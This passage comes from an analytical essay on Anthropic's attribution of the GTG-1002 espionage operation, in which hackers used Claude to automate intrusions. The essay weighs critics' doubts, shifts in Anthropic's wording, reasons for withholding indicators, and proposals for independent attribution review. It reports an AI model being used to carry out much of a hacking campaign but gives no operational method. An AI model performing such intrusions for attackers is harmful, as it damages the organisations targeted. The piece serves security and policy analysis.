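It is unclear which holiday Klein meant. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and banned accounts over the next ten days, so the hackers had probably lost access before China's National Day break began on 1 October. The last public holiday before that to fall on a weekday was Monday 2 June, for the Dragon Boat Festival. If Klein meant that holiday, the operation had been running for more than three months, and the evidence might be a single quiet Monday. If he meant the October break, the hackers must have stayed active longer than the report suggests.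 Anthropic could have settled this by publishing the days on which the accounts were active, without naming a victim or a server.

### Doubts about who the hackers were

Many of the critics objected that Anthropic had not given them evidence they could check, but did not propose another culprit. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a security consultant known as Kostas T, who complained that the report contained no indicator of compromise "or attribution hint". An offensive security specialist called djnn listed what such reports usually contain, including domains, file fingerprints and the addresses behind phishing emails, and wrote that little of Anthropic's account was verifiable. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no actionable intelligence. The security weblog mbgsec (2025) made the same complaint, noting that the report included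 no code or records of network traffic.

Other critics thought the attribution was odd because China has capable AI models of its own. The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers had to use Anthropic's AI if China was doing so well in the field. According to mbgsec, hackers with an advanced system would want to keep it secret and running for a long time. Using Claude exposed the system to an American company that looks for misuse.

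This objection has some force, but it is weaker than it seems. Anthropic can only catch hackers who use Claude, so the cautious ones who run Chinese models on their own computers will never appear in its reports. People linked to the Chinese state have also chosen American models in other cases. In 2026, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state security bureau had been using Claude for its daily briefings. OpenAI called it "ironic" that two Chinese operations had used ChatGPT to criticise American AI policy, and said it could not determine why. A contractor paid by results might choose the best tool and accept the risk.

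Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also found the choice of Claude strange, but she suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted Anthropic to notice them, as a message to Washington about what Beijing could do. That would explain why Chinese state hackers would be so careless. But her theory is hard to test, because if carelessness is as good a sign of the Chinese state as secrecy, the hackers' choice of model can't help identify them.

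### Doubts about what the AI did

Much of the criticism concerned a separate claim, that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, from heise online, quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the affair a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get AI models to produce results nobody else could get.

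Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, raised the missing indicators and the AI's role in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025). He wrote that Claude seemed to have worked more reliably for the hackers than such tools usually do. He also noted that Anthropic itself reported frequent fabrications by the model and only a few successful break-ins.

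Even if all these doubts about the AI's role were justified, they would reveal almost nothing about who was responsible, since either a Chinese agency or a lone criminal could have run the operation with much or little automation. The doubts matter to attribution only because they affect Anthropic's credibility. If the company had exaggerated the AI's role, readers would have more reason to ask for proof of its other claims.

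Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta also had an interest in the argument because it released openly available models. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it does not help determine whether the hackers were Chinese.

### The Chinese government's reply

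A Bloomberg reporter asked about the allegation at the Chinese foreign ministry's daily briefing on 14 November. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was "not familiar with the specifics". He called such accusations groundless and without evidence, and said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law.

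Lin did not offer any evidence against the claim or suggest who else might have been responsible, although the headline in The Star described it as "refuted by China". His reply is almost no use as evidence either way, because a government would probably issue the same denial whether or not it was responsible. His complaint about the lack of evidence was largely fair as a description of what Anthropic had published, but it could not show what Anthropic had in its records.

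### How the wording changed

Anthropic described its certainty differently in different places:

| Text | Wording of the attribution |
|---|---|
| Full report, 13 November 2025 | An operation "conducted by a Chinese state-sponsored group" |
| Blog post, 13 November 2025 | A group "we assess with high confidence was" Chinese and state-sponsored |
| Full report, copy dated 16 November 2025 | The same as on 13 November |
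| Report on misuse, September 2026 | A "suspected state-sponsored campaign" |

The full report stated as fact who was responsible and gave no sign of uncertainty. The blog post, published the same day, made clear that this was a judgement, and Fortune (2025) repeated the "high confidence" wording on 14 November.

Anthropic explained two edits to the blog post on 14 November, neither of which concerned the attribution. It added a link to the full report and corrected the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

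"Suspected" is harder to interpret. It normally means less than "high confidence", and the sentence in the September 2026 report does not mention China. But the report's introduction also uses "suspected state-sponsored groups" as a general term for such hackers, so the word may be Anthropic's usual wording. Because the report does not explain the word, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic had found a reason for doubt.

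Other people can leave out the caveats entirely. Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in the public catalogue of threat groups, states as fact that the group is Chinese and state-sponsored. It also says that the campaign lasted 18 months and focused on military and energy data, details that do not appear in Anthropic's report. An AI developer or security company that checked a suspicious account against the catalogue could rely on those details.

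### Reasons for withholding evidence

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to give them to the general public. There are good reasons for a developer to hold some evidence back:

- Naming a victim can embarrass it and attract other attackers before it has repaired its systems. Even an internal server name in a published log may be enough to identify it.
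- Police or an intelligence agency may be watching a server that the hackers still use. If the developer publishes the address, the hackers will probably abandon it.
- A government or security company may have supplied the decisive evidence on condition that the developer keep it secret.
- A ban tells hackers that the developer has caught them, but not how. If they learn which mistake exposed them, they can avoid repeating it.

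These reasons apply much more to some evidence than to the rest. An attacker's network address often reveals nothing about the victims, and an investigation that is active in September may be over by the following spring. The operator can also learn from what a developer does disclose. Klein revealed the working hours and the holiday, which hackers could easily disguise next time, but gave no details of the infrastructure, though those would have been more persuasive.

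Withholding indicators also puts people outside the private sharing arrangements at a disadvantage. Murray pointed out that organisations could not use the report to find out whether they were victims too. Anthropic notified the affected organisations it knew about, but any others that the hackers might have attacked without using Claude would have needed the indicators to discover the connection. Meanwhile, mbgsec argued that Anthropic had published enough about the method for a capable hacker to copy it.

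None of the reasons for secrecy required Anthropic to leave out the subject of attribution entirely. In its report, it could have described the kinds of evidence it had, as Klein did in the interview, and said how strong each was. For example, it could have said how many of the servers earlier groups had also used, whether anyone else had access to them, and whether the groups used them in the same months. Readers would still have had to trust Anthropic, but they would have known what evidence its attribution rested on.

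### What later reports let outsiders find

Anthropic included far more indicators in its September 2026 report. It listed addresses that several criminal groups had connected from and named malware used by the Russian espionage operator GTG-20006, but it gave no list for GTG-10007, the Chinese hacking group in Changsha. OpenAI's June 2026 report on the two Chinese influence campaigns contains screenshots, hashtags and descriptions of posts, but no separate list of indicators.

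| What the developer published | What an outsider can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses used by the criminal group GTG-50020 | Search network records for connections from them | Who was using each address at the time |
| Names of GTG-20006's malware | Compare them with other companies' findings | Which Russian agency, if any, the operators served |
| The identifier shared by LKM Company's fake news sites | Look for more sites on the same deployment | Who paid for the articles |
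| Project codes and codenames from the Iranian propaganda institutions | Search for them in public documents and posts | Whether the users were employees or contractors |
| Hashtags and screenshots from the campaign against data centres | Find similar posts and examine the accounts | Whether ChatGPT wrote them, and for whom |

Some published items are easy to misuse. In the case of the surveillance vendor S2T, Anthropic listed hashtags that the user's software tracked, but warned that they were "not indicators of the actor". Anyone who treated accounts using those hashtags as suspects might have investigated the people S2T's customers wanted to watch.

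Social media evidence can also disappear. X appears to have suspended all the accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data, and OpenAI said X acted independently of OpenAI's assessment. This somewhat supports the view that the accounts were fake, but it does not show that anyone in China ran them. A researcher examining the accounts now may have only OpenAI's screenshots.

Outsiders can sometimes check more by combining two companies' reports. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI compared code from users' conversations with GOVERSHELL, malware that Volexity described in its own report that month. According to The Stack, Volexity had published indicators and techniques with its report. A researcher could use these to study GOVERSHELL and judge whether OpenAI's description fitted it, but only OpenAI could compare the malware with the code in the conversations.

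### Why a match rarely identifies a government

Suppose a developer publishes the address of a server that hackers used in September. A hospital searches its records and finds that the same server logged in to its network that month with a stolen password. The hospital now has good evidence that it was a victim of the same operation, and it can look for malware and stolen files. If 40 organisations find the address in their records, each match confirms that someone used the server for attacks, but not that a government paid for it.

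Identifying the government requires evidence of who controlled the server and whom they worked for. Such evidence might come from a hosting company's payment records, an intercepted message or a mistake by the hackers. Murray contrasted Anthropic's report with an advisory on Chinese espionage by the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners. The advisory included detailed indicators that helped defenders search their networks, but readers who accepted that China was responsible still had to rely largely on the agencies' judgement.

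Indicators can help with attribution indirectly. The 40 victims might turn out to be embassies and defence ministries, which would suggest espionage, or online shops, which would suggest crime. Another security company might recognise the server as one that a criminal gang had rented in the same week. Publishing indicators therefore lets outsiders look for evidence against the developer's conclusion instead of relying on its word.

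In the GTG-1002 case, file fingerprints would have been less useful than some critics implied. The hackers relied mostly on open-source tools that security professionals also use, so a search for those tools would have produced many innocent matches. The addresses of the hackers' own servers would have been much more useful, if Anthropic had also given the dates when the hackers used them.

### Independent review

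A developer could also show its confidential evidence to someone whom both it and the public trust, such as an independent body that attributes cyberattacks. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for such a body in February 2017. It would investigate attacks by governments and publish the evidence, and he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Later that year, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium in a study that Microsoft sponsored. The consortium would consist of technical and policy experts from companies and universities and operate independently of governments. It would investigate when victims asked it to and publish its findings for others to review.

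The RAND proposal would need some changes to suit a case like GTG-1002, because no single organisation holds all the evidence. Anthropic has the conversations, the victims have traces of the break-ins, and other companies or governments may have the records that tie the servers to earlier Chinese groups. A smaller panel could start with the developer's files and work as follows:

1. The developer gives a few outside analysts supervised access to the records, under a confidentiality agreement.
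2. The analysts judge separately whether the accounts share an operator, where the operator is, whom the operator works for and what part a government played. They do this before they see the developer's conclusions.
3. If a judgement depends on another company's work, they ask that company for its evidence.
4. They publish their conclusions, the kinds of evidence behind each one and any disagreements, but no victims' names or secret sources.

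For GTG-1002, such a panel could check Klein's claims about working hours and holidays against the logs. The infrastructure claim would be harder to check if a partner refused to explain how it had linked the earlier servers to China. In that case, the panel should say that it had confirmed the overlap but not the identity of the earlier groups.

Review would take time, so a developer could not wait for it before banning accounts or warning victims. The reviewers would also read private conversations, some of which might belong to innocent users the investigators had included by mistake. If the developer chose and paid the reviewers, they might be reluctant to contradict it. Funding from several companies would reduce this problem, but those companies might all be American competitors with similar views of China.

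Beijing would probably reject the panel's findings as readily as it rejected Anthropic's. Including analysts from countries outside the dispute could make the findings more persuasive to other governments, but some partners might then withhold their most sensitive evidence. One of the companies that already received the GTG-1002 indicators could publish its own assessment sooner. It could say whether it agreed that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, and whether it based that view on its own records or only on Anthropic's.
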